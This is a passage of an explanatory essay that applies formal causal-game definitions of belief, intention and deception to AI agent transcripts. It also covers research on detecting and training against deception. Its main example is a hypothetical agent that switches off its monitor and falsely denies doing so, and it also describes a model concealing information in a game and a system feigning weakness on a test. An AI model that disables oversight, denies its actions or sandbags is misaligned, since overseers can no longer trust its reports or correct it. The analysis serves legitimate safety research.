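# Causal-game definitions of deception applied to transcripts of AI agents

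## Deception, causal games and the records agents leave

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and send messages without a person approving each step. Some agents have switched off monitoring software, and some have denied actions recorded in their logs. Whether this is deception, as people readily call it, depends on what the agent believed and what it was trying to bring about, neither of which is recorded in a log file. Researchers, many of them at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, have been working on definitions of belief, intention and deception that an analyst can compute. They write these definitions for causal games, which are diagrams of who knows what, who decides what and who gains, with rules for how each part depends on the others.

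Suppose an agent, while tidying up a server, stops the monitor that records its commands. Its overseer (the person or system that monitors the agent) later asks whether it touched the monitor, and the agent answers no. The answer would read the same under several explanations. The agent may have wanted the overseer to think the record was complete. It may have been wrong because some other command stopped the monitor as a side effect and the agent never noticed. Or it may have answered out of habit, because training made that reply likely after similar questions, with the overseer's beliefs playing no part.

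The possibility that seemingly deceptive behaviour is only a habit should be taken seriously. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) sorts deceptive behaviour by what drives it, on a scale adapted from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and cannot stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. One could test whether the dog is more like the poker player by watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining regardless, that suggests conditioning. The paper's machine counterpart to the dog is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Such a model probably isn't trying to get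 Alice to believe anything in particular.

### Deceiving, lying, erring and keeping quiet

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon gives the traditional definition of deceiving as, roughly, intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The philosopher Thomas Carson weakened the last clause to require only that the deceiver not believe it to be true. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but intentionally convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her under Carson's definition.

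*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) adopts Carson's wording and turns it into three formal conditions. The difference between Carson's definition and the older one matters for AI agents because an agent that no longer knows whether the monitor is running, but assures the overseer that it is, can deceive under Carson's definition but not under the older one.

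On the traditional account, a liar tells another person something the liar believes is false, intending that person to believe it. The lie doesn't have to succeed, whereas deceiving requires that a false belief result. If an overseer keeps a second copy of the log and disbelieves the agent's "no", the agent may have lied but has not deceived the overseer. It is also possible to deceive someone with a true statement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. An agent could do the same by replying, accurately, that the monitor was healthy at the start of the run.

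Ward and colleagues want a definition of deception that excludes two kinds of mistake. In their first example, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99 per cent accurate calls it in, believes the call, and is wrong. The player ends up with a false belief, but the umpire shares it. In their second example, a submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and the receiving crew gets the wrong location. The sender knows the truth but never meant to cause the error. Some philosophers allow for accidental deception, but the work on causal games does not.

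Philosophers disagree about whether concealment is deception. Some say that a person who hides a section of the newspaper so that a friend won't learn of an earthquake has deceived the friend. Mahon sets out the reply that the friend is ignorant but has not acquired a false belief, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking that it is Riga. An agent that stops a monitor may cause either ignorance or a false belief. An overseer who notices the gap in the log doesn't know what happened during it, but one who takes the empty log to mean that nothing happened now believes something false, and the agent may have counted on that.

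*Four Bridges* (2026), which measures how readily language models deceive in a multi-player game, counts withholding information as deceptive. In one run, the model Qwen3.6-27B knew that the East room was deadly and saw that Player 2 had picked it. It reasoned privately that it should not reveal this, then sent a friendly message taking North for itself and leaving West and South for the others. Whether this is deception on the traditional definition is debatable, since Player 2 had already chosen East. It could count under a variant of Carson's definition, in which causing someone to persist in a false belief is enough, because the message treats East as Player 2's room. Another run fits the traditional definition without this variant, because the same model planned to steer Player 2 towards the deadly room and proposed a division of rooms that did so.

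### Why the definitions look at behaviour

These definitions depend on belief and intention, and researchers dispute whether an AI system has either. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, note that no theory of intention for AI agents is generally accepted. They cite Murray Shanahan's warning against describing AI systems with words like "believes" and "intends", and point to earlier work that defined lying for language models without mentioning intent, because nobody had clearly defined intention for them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) similarly argues that an agent deceives only if it misleads another while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts, and that experimenters who cannot establish both should be careful with mental vocabulary.

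A behavioural definition of belief tries to avoid the dispute about what goes on inside an agent by specifying what the agent would do in given circumstances. For example, an agent might count as believing a statement if it acts as it would after seeing that the statement is true. An analyst can then use the word "belief" for that pattern of behaviour without taking a position in the philosophy of mind.

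There is some evidence that the pattern exists. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that attributing beliefs to early models was not much use, but that highly capable models behave coherently enough for such attributions to predict what they do. It adds that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything, but this does not undermine a behavioural definition. Smith and colleagues raise a more serious problem. With animals, one can guess the motive (food, safety, mates) and infer the belief from the action. With language models, the motive is unknown too, and changing the prompt may change the belief itself, so several combinations of belief and goal can fit the same behaviour. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

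### How a causal game works

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out the framework, whose full name is a structural causal game. It is a graph with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. It has three kinds of variables. Chance variables are features of the situation that no agent in the game chooses, decision variables are chosen by agents, and utility variables are numbers that measure how well things turn out for a given agent.

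*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (the decision). The floor is icy, so the mouse's position (a chance variable) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The arrows run from decision to position and from position to utility.

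Two things here are up to luck, the slip and the place of the cheese. A setting is one way that all such factors can turn out. This game has four settings, and if the slip and the cheese are independent, their probabilities follow by multiplication:

| Ice | Cheese | Probability | If the mouse chooses right | If the mouse chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no slip | right | 0.675 | cheese | nothing |
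| no slip | left | 0.075 | nothing | cheese |
| slip | right | 0.225 | nothing | cheese |
| slip | left | 0.025 | cheese | nothing |

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's decision for everything it may observe. This mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its only non-random policies are "right" and "left". Expected utility is the average utility over settings, weighted by probability. Going right has an expected utility of 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70 and going left has 0.30, so the mouse should go right.

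If the mouse instead sees where the cheese is before it decides, the graph gains a variable for the cheese's position, with an arrow into the decision. An arrow into a decision is called an information link and is usually dotted. Without one, the agent decides without knowing that variable. With the link, a policy has to specify what the mouse does for each of the two positions it might see. The best policy is to head for the cheese, which earns 0.75.

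An intervention fixes a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes, to see what changes. If someone puts the original mouse in the right-hand square, it gets the cheese nine times in ten, whichever way it chose to go. An intervention can also change the rules, such as by putting the cheese on the left with probability 0.9. If the mouse learns of this change before settling on a policy, it switches to "left" and its expected reward is still 0.70. If the change comes afterwards and the mouse doesn't know, it goes right as before and its expected reward is 0.30. Building on the first case, Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

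We can also use the table to work out what would have happened if the mouse had chosen differently. Suppose it chose right and got nothing. Either it kept its footing and the cheese was on the left, or it slipped and the cheese was on the right. In both settings, choosing left would have got it the cheese, so left would certainly have been better in this run, even though left succeeds only three times in ten overall. The method is to keep only the settings that fit what was observed, change the decision, and read off the result, which is possible only because the rules of the game are known.

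When a game has several agents, the best policy for one depends on the policies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent could raise its own expected utility by changing only its own policy. A game can have more than one equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a job market where a worker, who is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, decides whether to go to university, and a hiring system sees the worker's education but not their temperament. This game has three types of equilibrium, worth 5, 4 and 3.5 to the worker. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a correct diagram of the game which policies the agents are following.

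### What a transcript holds

A transcript is the record of an agent's run: the prompts, the messages and tool calls the agent produced, the results that came back, and any visible reasoning. In the mouse's world, it would be a single cell of the table. The definitions of belief and intention need other cells, because they depend on what the agent would have told the overseer if it had seen that the monitor was still running, or if the overseer had been certain to trust it whatever it said. Anyone can fill in those cells for the mouse from the rules, but nobody has such a table for a language model.

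Researchers have automated the causal-game test for deception only once. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) wrote a program that decides whether a policy is deceptive by checking every setting of a toy game, and they warn that this may become intractable for realistic problems. A transcript, by contrast, covers only one setting, and usually incompletely.

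*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows that, in a single run, a system acting at random can look the same as one that is scheming. A system might flip one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to report having traded. A quarter of its runs will show an illicit trade and a false denial, though the system never chooses the denial for its effect on anyone. With many runs, an analyst would notice that the system confesses just as often to trades it never made, which does not benefit it.

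Asking the agent afterwards does not solve this problem. Shkolnikov considers a model told to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only that it has done so. When asked later for the number, it answers 7. But if the model runs without randomness until that last question, every run is in exactly the same state when the question arrives. The answers can still differ between runs, so no run was already holding its own number. Similarly, an agent's later account of why it stopped a monitor may be a story it produced when asked.

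Visible reasoning is better evidence. Smith and colleagues accept that a transcript is generally easy to label unambiguously when the model states its intent to deceive, and the friendly message in *Four Bridges* would look harmless without the reasoning beside it. But written reasoning does not always reflect what drives the behaviour, and an analyst who relied on it alone would label deception as honest whenever the model had not written down its intent. Agents that use tools provide further evidence that chatbots mostly don't, because their actions can contradict what they say.

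In an oversight-disabling episode, an agent switches off or weakens a means of monitoring or correcting its behavior. The tool calls can show that the agent did this, but it may have said nothing to anyone, so it can be unclear whether the overseer came to believe anything false.

A denial episode is a run in which an agent falsely denies having done something when asked about it. The transcript can contain both the act and the denial, but these don't establish why the agent denied the act or whether the overseer believed the denial.

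## The three-condition definition and a game of denial

Ward and colleagues turn the agent's reason for a denial, and the overseer's belief after hearing it, into conditions on a causal game. Their definition applies to a signaller S, a target T and a proposition φ, which can be any statement about the values of variables in the game, such as "the monitor is untouched". S deceives T about φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
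2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

"Believes" and "intentionally causes" have technical meanings here. An agent believes φ if it acts as it would if it observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ is false. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is the reason for its choice, meaning that if the outcome were certain anyway, another policy would be at least as good for the agent.

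The condition on S's own belief follows Carson's wording. The intention condition follows him less closely, because his deceiver intentionally causes a false belief, whereas S only has to cause a decision intentionally. The reason for this change is practical. An agent that gains when nobody investigates has no use for the overseer's beliefs except as a way to get that decision, and the definition of belief refers to decisions anyway. But an agent can intentionally cause a decision without intentionally causing a false belief. Suppose an agent has disabled the monitor and talks the overseer out of investigating by accurately pointing out how much investigations cost. The overseer would still have investigated if it had known that the monitor was off. All three conditions then hold for "the monitor is untouched", although the agent never mentioned the monitor. Some people would call this deception,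 while others would say that the agent persuaded the overseer and kept quiet about the rest.

None of the conditions refers to what S says, so S can deceive without lying. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) relies on this feature when it adopts the definition. It describes an agent that Starace and Soule built to mislead language models playing a text-based role-playing game. The agent steered the player with true statements and selective framing, rather than invented facts, in 95.8 per cent of its successful deceptions, so a fact-checker would have missed nearly all of them.

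### The denial game

The main worked example of Ward and colleagues is a "war game". A signaller is strong or weak and either defends or retreats. A target sees only this choice and decides whether to attack. The denial game below relabels this game and keeps all the published probabilities and payoffs. The signaller becomes the agent and the target becomes the overseer. "Strong" becomes "untouched", "weak" becomes "disabled", defending becomes denying, retreating becomes admitting, and attacking becomes investigating.

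The monitor is untouched with probability 0.9 and disabled with probability 0.1. The agent sees the monitor's state, then either denies or admits having disabled the monitor. The overseer sees this report but not the monitor's state, and either investigates or lets the agent continue. In the graph, information links run from the monitor's state to the agent's decision and from the agent's decision to the overseer's decision, but not from the monitor's state to the overseer's decision.

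The overseer gains 1 for the right decision, which is to investigate if the monitor was disabled and to continue if it wasn't. The agent gains 2 if the overseer continues, plus 1 if its report is true.

| Monitor | Report | Overseer | Agent gains | Overseer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untouched | deny | continue | 3 | 1 |
| untouched | deny | investigate | 1 | 0 |
| untouched | admit | continue | 2 | 1 |
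| untouched | admit | investigate | 0 | 0 |
| disabled | deny | continue | 2 | 0 |
| disabled | deny | investigate | 0 | 1 |
| disabled | admit | continue | 3 | 0 |
| disabled | admit | investigate | 1 | 1 |

The agent mildly prefers to tell the truth in this game. If the overseer were going to continue regardless of what the agent said, an agent that had disabled the monitor would get a higher payoff from admitting it (3) than from denying it (2). It has a reason to lie only because an admission leads to an investigation.

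Suppose the overseer's policy is to investigate if the agent admits and to continue if it denies. The agent has four non-random policies:

| Agent's policy | Gain if untouched (0.9) | Gain if disabled (0.1) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| always deny | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| report honestly | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| always report the opposite | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| always admit | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Always denying earns 0.1 more on average than the next best policy. The whole difference comes from the one run in ten when the monitor is disabled, where a false denial earns 2 and an admission earns 1.

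Denials from an agent that always denies carry no information, so after hearing one the overseer should still assign probability 0.9 to the monitor being untouched. Continuing then earns it 0.9 on average and investigating earns it 0.1, so it should continue even if it knows the agent's policy exactly. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so this pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium.

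Honest reporting is not part of any equilibrium. If the agent were honest, the overseer would do best to continue after a denial and investigate after an admission. But the agent does better against that policy by always denying, as the table shows.

In another equilibrium, the agent always admits, even when it has not touched the monitor, and the overseer investigates only if it hears a denial. The agent's reports are then false nine times in ten. The false reports don't mislead the overseer, because it continues, which is the right decision when the monitor is untouched. So false statements do not guarantee false beliefs in this framework.

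Game theorists have an argument for setting the always-admit equilibrium aside. The game goes back to a 1987 paper by In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, in which a man chooses beer or quiche for breakfast in front of someone who would like to fight him if he is weak. In *Lecture 3* of a game theory course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) applies Cho and Kreps's "intuitive criterion" to that game. In the denial game, an agent that disabled the monitor gets 3 in the always-admit equilibrium and could get at most 2 by denying. It has no reason to deny, so an overseer who unexpectedly hears a denial should conclude that the monitor is untouched, and continue. But then an agent that hasn't touched the monitor would gain by denying, so the equilibrium fails the criterion. The always-deny equilibrium passes, which is some reason to expect it, although a trained agent may not behave as the criterion predicts.

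### Checking the conditions in the disabled case

Take a run in which the agent has disabled the monitor, denies it, and the overseer continues. The proposition is "the monitor is untouched".

To check intention, the analyst compares the agent's policy with a reference policy, here honest reporting. Always denying yields an expected gain of 2.9, and honesty yields 2.8. If the overseer were certain to continue in the disabled case, whatever it heard, an honest agent would gain 3 in that case instead of 1, and its expected gain would rise to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0. Always denying would still yield 2.9, so the agent would do better to be honest. Its reason for denying was therefore to get the overseer to continue.

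The overseer would continue if it observed that the monitor was untouched and investigate if it observed that the monitor was disabled. In this run it continues, so it believes that the monitor is untouched, which is false.

The overseer counts as believing that the monitor is untouched because it acts as if it were certain, although it assigns this a probability of only 0.9. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all or nothing may measure deception less precisely than a continuous scale would. The overseer's confidence was already 0.9 before the agent replied, and the denial did not raise it. The agent withheld an admission that would have corrected the overseer. Under the traditional definition, one could argue about whether the agent caused a false belief or allowed one to persist. This distinction makes no difference in the causal game, because the overseer would have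 decided differently under the honest policy.

The last condition is that the agent does not believe that the monitor is untouched. Under the definition, belief depends only on the agent's behaviour, not on what it can see. The agent makes the same denial whether the monitor is untouched or disabled. Its behaviour does not respond to the proposition, so it does not count as believing it. Oddly, it also does not count as believing this in the other nine runs out of ten, where it can see that the monitor is untouched. This does not change the verdict, because the proposition is true in those runs and the overseer is not mistaken.

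A small change in the wording of this condition would reverse the result. Starace and colleagues restate the three conditions faithfully, but when they translate them for algorithms, they add that the algorithm's behaviour "would differ if φ were actually true". An agent that always denies would behave the same way if the monitor really were untouched. Read literally, the added clause would therefore classify the agent as not deceptive in the game that Ward and colleagues use to illustrate the definition. The original wording handles denials better, since always denying everything is among the simplest ways to deceive an overseer.

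All three conditions therefore hold, but only when the monitor is disabled. The agent follows the same policy in every run, and that policy produces a true report nine times in ten. An analyst who sampled one run would most likely see the agent correctly say that it had not touched the monitor.

### The submarine and the umpire

The definition excludes the submarine's garbled message and the tennis umpire's mistaken call for different reasons, which depend on where the noise enters the graph.

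In the submarine case, noise can garble the sender's message before it reaches the other crew. When it does, the crew believes something false that the sender does not believe, but the sender did not intentionally cause the crew's decision. It chose an honest message so that the crew would decide correctly, and guaranteeing the wrong decision in the runs where noise garbles the message would not make any other policy more attractive. The same would be true of an agent that admitted disabling a monitor if a faulty ticketing system delivered its reply as "no changes made".

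In the umpire case, the noise comes between the ball and the umpire. The umpire intends the player to accept the call, but he meets the test for believing it himself. He calls the ball in, as he would if he knew it was in, and would have called it out if he had known it was out. The corresponding agent runs a status command that wrongly shows the monitor as running, then reports that the monitor is running.

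Before treating a false denial as deceptive, an investigator would therefore need to check what the agent had observed when it replied and whether its reply reached the overseer intact. If the status command did return "running", a complete transcript should contain that output, but it may not contain the version of the reply that the overseer read.

### An exhaustive check for deception

In a game this small, the program that Sahbane and colleagues wrote can do all of this checking. Its inputs are the game, the policies of both agents, a reference policy, the names of the signaller and the target, and the proposition. It then goes through the settings one at a time. In each, it works out:

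- whether the signaller intends to cause the target's decision, compared with the reference policy;
- whether the target believes the proposition, and whether the signaller does;
- whether the proposition is true.

If it finds a setting where the signaller intends the decision, the target believes the proposition, the signaller does not believe it, and the proposition is false, it stops and labels the policy deceptive. If it checks every setting without finding one, it labels the policy non-deceptive.

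The denial game has only two settings. When the monitor is untouched, the proposition is true and the program moves on. When the monitor is disabled, a policy of always denying it meets every condition and the program returns "deceptive". The program does not return "deceptive" for an honest policy, because the agent admits disabling the monitor, the overseer investigates, and nobody acts on a false belief.

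Because the program tries every setting, it never misses a case of deception or raises a false alarm, relative to the definition and game it is given. Sahbane and colleagues used it during training as a shield, a check that stops a learning agent from adopting a forbidden policy. Training starts from a policy known to be safe. Whenever the program finds a policy that would earn more, it tests that policy for deception against the current safe one and adopts it only if it passes. In the denial game, the shield would reject the policy of always denying and leave the agent with the honest policy, which earns 0.1 less per game.

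They compared shielding with path-specific objectives, a method from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). Designers can use this method when they do not want an agent to use some part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as a means to its ends. They may be unable to say which political beliefs a recommendation system should encourage, but they can train it without rewarding it for changing them. During training, the agent gets credit for the effects of its actions only along approved paths in the graph. On the other paths, the training procedure substitutes the values that would have arisen under some default action. The agent may still change people's beliefs by accident, so the method is safe only if accidental changes are unlikely to do harm.

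In the war game, the method removes the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's. In the denial game, this would mean training the agent as if its report did not affect whether the overseer investigates. The only remaining incentive is the gain of 1 for a true report, so the agent learns to be honest.

Sahbane and colleagues designed another game to show what this approach gives up. A number X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The signaller sees X and sends a number to the target, who bets on the value of X. The signaller gains something when the bet is right. But one time in ten, a switch that only the signaller can see is on, and then the signaller gains more if the target bets on the number after X (with 0 following 2).

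The signaller's best policy is to report X truthfully when the switch is off and report the next number when it is on. The target should still follow the reports, because they are right nine times in ten, while a blind guess is right one time in three. When the switch is on, the signaller deceives the target. For example, if X is 0, the signaller reports 1 and the target bets on 1.

Cutting the arrow between the two decisions removes the signaller's opportunity to deceive, but also its only way to gain anything. All its policies are then equally good, so the signaller learns nothing and the target gets no help. Shielding blocks only the policy of misreporting when the switch is on, and the signaller learns to report X truthfully.

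| Training method | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| no protection | deceptive, highest reward | deceptive, highest reward |
| path-specific objectives | not deceptive, best honest policy | not deceptive, worse than the best honest policy |
| shielding | not deceptive, best honest policy | not deceptive, best honest policy |

The comparison favours shielding, but it rests on two games simple enough to solve by hand. The number game is more relevant to oversight, because people want an agent's reports to influence what its overseer does, and path-specific objectives would train the agent as if its reports had no influence. Path-specific objectives do well in the denial game only because the agent gets some utility from a true report in itself.

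Shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and Sahbane and colleagues do not know whether it will reliably find good safe policies from there. They tested it on single-step games in which the target's policy was fixed. The number of settings also grows quickly, and twenty independent yes-or-no factors produce more than a million. For larger problems, Sahbane and colleagues suggest drawing settings at random, but this removes the guarantee of never missing a case. Even in the denial game, ten random draws would miss the disabled case about 35 per cent of the time.

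### What the program needs to know

The program requires as input what would happen in situations that never arise, which is probably a bigger obstacle to using it on real agents than computing power. The 2.8 for honesty, and therefore the conclusion about intention, depends on how the overseer would respond to an admission. If the overseer would have let the agent continue, honesty would have earned 3.0, and the agent would have had no need to deny anything. No number of transcripts from an agent that always denies can show how the overseer would respond, because none of them contains an admission.

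The verdict on intention depends just as much on the payoffs. It requires 2.8 to be less than 2.9 and 3.0 to be at least 2.9. Modest changes to the payoffs can alter that ordering, and nobody knows how much a language model gains from a true report.

One could try to fill the gaps with experiments, such as telling a model that the monitor is off and seeing whether its report changes. But Smith and colleagues point out that language models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The model's response to the altered prompt may therefore show how it plays an unmonitored agent rather than what it would have done in the original run.

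The program also assumes that there is a single game to analyse. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, explain that standard causal games assume all agents share one correct picture of the situation and of each other's beliefs about it. In their example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities truthfully. The human can already see the capabilities and will deploy the system only if it is honest. The system wrongly thinks the test is for dangerous capabilities, that the human can't see them, and that only a weak system will be deployed. So a highly capable system pretends to be weak, and the human, who sees through this, never deploys it.

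This behaviour is not an equilibrium of the game as either the human or the system understands it. An analyst who gave the program the human's version would find that the human had no false belief about the system's capabilities, and so no deception. With the system's version, the analyst would be examining an attempt to mislead a human who can't see the truth. The program can't determine which version to use.

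More recent work has made game-based methods work on language models by dropping the requirement to compute beliefs and intentions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, set up a game between an agent and a monitor, a second model that reads the agent's full run and writes a critique of any deception in it. A fixed verifier, also a language model, scores the critique, and the agent loses reward when the verifier upholds an accusation. They prove that if the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty is larger than the agent's gain from deceiving, the agent is honest at every equilibrium. In the denial game, a penalty above 1 for each false denial would be enough, because denials are false one time in ten and always denying is worth only 0.1 more than honesty.

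A small finite version of their game can be solved exactly by working backwards from the end. Li and colleagues say this is intractable when the moves are free-form language, so they approximate the solution by training the agent and the monitor together. On a role-playing benchmark, their method did 26 per cent better at reducing deception than the strongest alternative they tried. It relies on a language model to judge whether the run contains evidence of deception, rather than requiring anyone to specify what the overseer believes or what the agent would have done otherwise. But the transcript has the same gaps for a model as for a human analyst.

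## Belief as acting on a proposition

An overseer may let an agent continue after the agent denies touching the monitor because the denial convinced it, because it already thought the monitor was untouched, or because it has no time to investigate. Ward and colleagues would say that the overseer believes the monitor is untouched in the first two cases but not in the third, because there it would continue even if it saw that the monitor was off.

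Under the causal-game definition, an agent believes a proposition φ when it acts as it would if it observed that φ is true, and it would act differently if it observed that φ is false.

Philosophers distinguish believing a proposition from "accepting" it, which means acting as though one knew it to be true. Ward and colleagues equate the two. They add the second clause of their definition so that an analyst can infer belief from behaviour, since an action that an agent would take whether or not it believed the proposition is not evidence of the belief.

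To apply the definition, the analyst draws a second version of the game with an extra information link that lets the agent see whether φ is true before it decides. D is the agent's action in the original game, and D(true) and D(false) are its actions in the second version when it sees that φ is true or false, respectively. The agent believes φ if D = D(true) and D(true) ≠ D(false).

In the denial game, φ is "the monitor is untouched", and the extra link for the overseer runs from the monitor's state to its decision. The overseer that continues after a denial passes the test. Three agents that have disabled the monitor get different results:

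| | D | D(true) | D(false) | Believes "untouched"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overseer, after a denial | continue | continue | investigate | yes |
| honest agent, misled by a faulty status command | deny | deny | admit | yes |
| honest agent that has seen the monitor's state | admit | deny | admit | no, believes "disabled" |
| agent that always denies | deny | deny | deny | no |

An agent therefore cannot believe φ and its opposite at the same decision, because its action would have to match both D(true) and D(false), which differ. It also cannot have a false belief about something it already observes. The extra link would give it no new information, so whenever φ is false, its action is already D(false).

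### What acceptance leaves out

Acceptance avoids the dispute over what goes on inside an AI system. Ward and colleagues also argue that it is the relevant notion when agents have incentives to influence each other's behaviour. This seems right for the denial game, where the agent gains nothing from the overseer's private confidence.

One drawback of this definition is that it does not capture degrees of confidence. The overseer in the denial game continues whenever it thinks the monitor is more likely untouched than disabled, so it counts as believing that the monitor is untouched whether its confidence is 51 or 99 per cent. The confidence required also depends on the payoffs. If continuing with a disabled monitor gives the overseer −20 instead of 0, then at 90 per cent confidence that the monitor is untouched, continuing is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, and investigating is worth 0.1.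 The overseer therefore investigates, as it would if it had seen that the monitor was disabled. Under the definition, it believes that the monitor is disabled, although it thinks this only 10 per cent likely.

Adding an option can remove the belief without changing the overseer's confidence. If the payoffs are the original ones but the overseer can also order a spot check worth 0.95 to it in either state, it will choose the spot check at 90 per cent confidence. It would never do so if it were certain of either state, so it believes neither that the monitor is untouched nor that it is disabled.

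The definition's other drawback is that it doesn't count beliefs that have no effect on action. Suppose company rules require the overseer to investigate every gap in a log. An agent could fully convince the overseer that the monitor was untouched, and the overseer would still investigate. Most people would say the agent had deceived the overseer, but under the definition the overseer has no belief about whether the monitor was touched.

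### An agent that always denies

This second drawback matters most for the agent's own belief. An agent that always denies a proposition fails the second clause, so Ward and colleagues say it does not believe the proposition. Starace and colleagues, restating a fuller paper that Ward and his co-authors published later in 2023, instead say that an unresponsive agent's belief cannot be identified from its behaviour.

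The third condition for deception requires only that the agent not believe the proposition, so it matters whether failing the test means that the agent does not believe it or that nobody can tell. On the first reading, every agent that denies unconditionally meets the condition. On the second, it is undecided whether such an agent meets it, and the same is true of the war game that Ward and colleagues use as their main example. They therefore have a good reason to prefer the first reading, but it treats missing evidence about the agent's belief as a finding that the agent does not believe the proposition.

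The agent also fails the test for believing that the monitor is *disabled*. In their version of the war game, Sahbane and colleagues write that the signaller does not believe it is weak, whereas the third condition requires that it not believe it is strong. This is probably a slip, but both statements are true of a signaller that always defends.

Three hypothetical agents have disabled the monitor and would deny it whatever they saw. One has read a status message showing that its command stopped the monitor. Another never checked and doesn't care. The last ran a faulty status command, which showed the monitor running, and took the result at face value. All three behave identically when the overseer asks, and all meet the third condition.

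The agent that read the message knew that its denial was false. The agent that never checked resembles Michael, who vouched for a bridge without any idea whether it was safe. Carson's definition of deceiving was meant to include Michael. But the agent with the faulty status command said what it took to be true. It made the same mistake as the tennis umpire and differs only in that it would have given the same answer had it known better. One might well blame it for that, but it is still strange to say that it did not believe what it said.

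An analyst can partly fix this by checking which status messages the agent had received, which would usually distinguish the misinformed agent from the others. This is weaker evidence of knowledge, because the agent may have ignored a message it received.

### Beliefs about the agent's own act

In an oversight-disabling episode, the overseer will also want to know whether the agent believed, when it ran the command, that the command would stop the monitor. The test runs into a formal limit here because it requires an arrow from the proposition to the decision. The proposition is about a result of that decision, so a chain of arrows already leads from the decision to the proposition, and the required arrow would complete a loop.

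The graph of a causal game cannot contain loops. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) allow loops between policies, since each agent's best policy can depend on the other's, but they do not allow loops between the events of the game.

Suppose a clean-up command stops the monitor, and the agent runs the command if and only if it sees the monitor still running afterwards. If the agent runs the command, the monitor stops, so the agent does not run it. If the agent does not run the command, the monitor keeps running, so the agent runs it. No outcome is consistent with these rules.

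One way around this is to change the proposition to "This script kills the monitor's process", a fact about the script that the agent could observe before deciding whether to run it. But if the agent would have run the script whatever it learned, the analyst again can't infer its belief from that decision. The analyst then needs a later decision that depends on whether the agent believes the monitor is off.

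Restarting the monitor could be such a decision. Suppose the agent denies having touched the monitor, then restarts it before finishing its task. If it would not have done so had it seen the monitor running, it accepted that the monitor was off. Smith and colleagues regard actions that contradict an agent's assertions as the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent.

The restart is good evidence only under some conditions. A cautious agent might start the monitor at the end of every task, which would make the command as uninformative as the denial. The agent might also have replied to the overseer before learning that the monitor was off, so the analyst has to check that no new status message arrived between the reply and the restart.

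It can also be unclear exactly what the agent believed. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home. It may be impossible to say whether this person believes the keycard is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket, because nothing they do depends on its exact location. Similarly, restarting the monitor suggests that the agent believed the monitor was off, but not that it believed it had switched the monitor off itself. It might have thought the monitor had crashed. A better test would be a decision that depends on the cause, such as whether the agent removes the line that switched the monitor off before running its clean-up script again.

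Researchers have used this kind of indirect evidence in experiments. Smith and colleagues describe models trained to treat the user as a particular gender without saying so directly. The models keep the belief out of their answers, but it changes how they behave towards the user.

### Looking for belief inside the model

If an agent's words and actions do not reveal a belief, the model's internal state might. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue for starting with the internal state. With people, an experimenter can offer bets or pay for accurate forecasts, and infer beliefs from the choices. A language model cannot receive the money and may have no preferences, but researchers can read and edit every number in its network. Herrmann and Levinstein were writing about models that did little except produce text, and an agent working on a server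 gives an analyst more behaviour to study, but their argument still applies to the agent that always denies.

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and predicts whether the text is true. Many probes rely on a "truth direction", a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling what a probe finds a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

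- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings are logically consistent and survive rephrasing, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same result.
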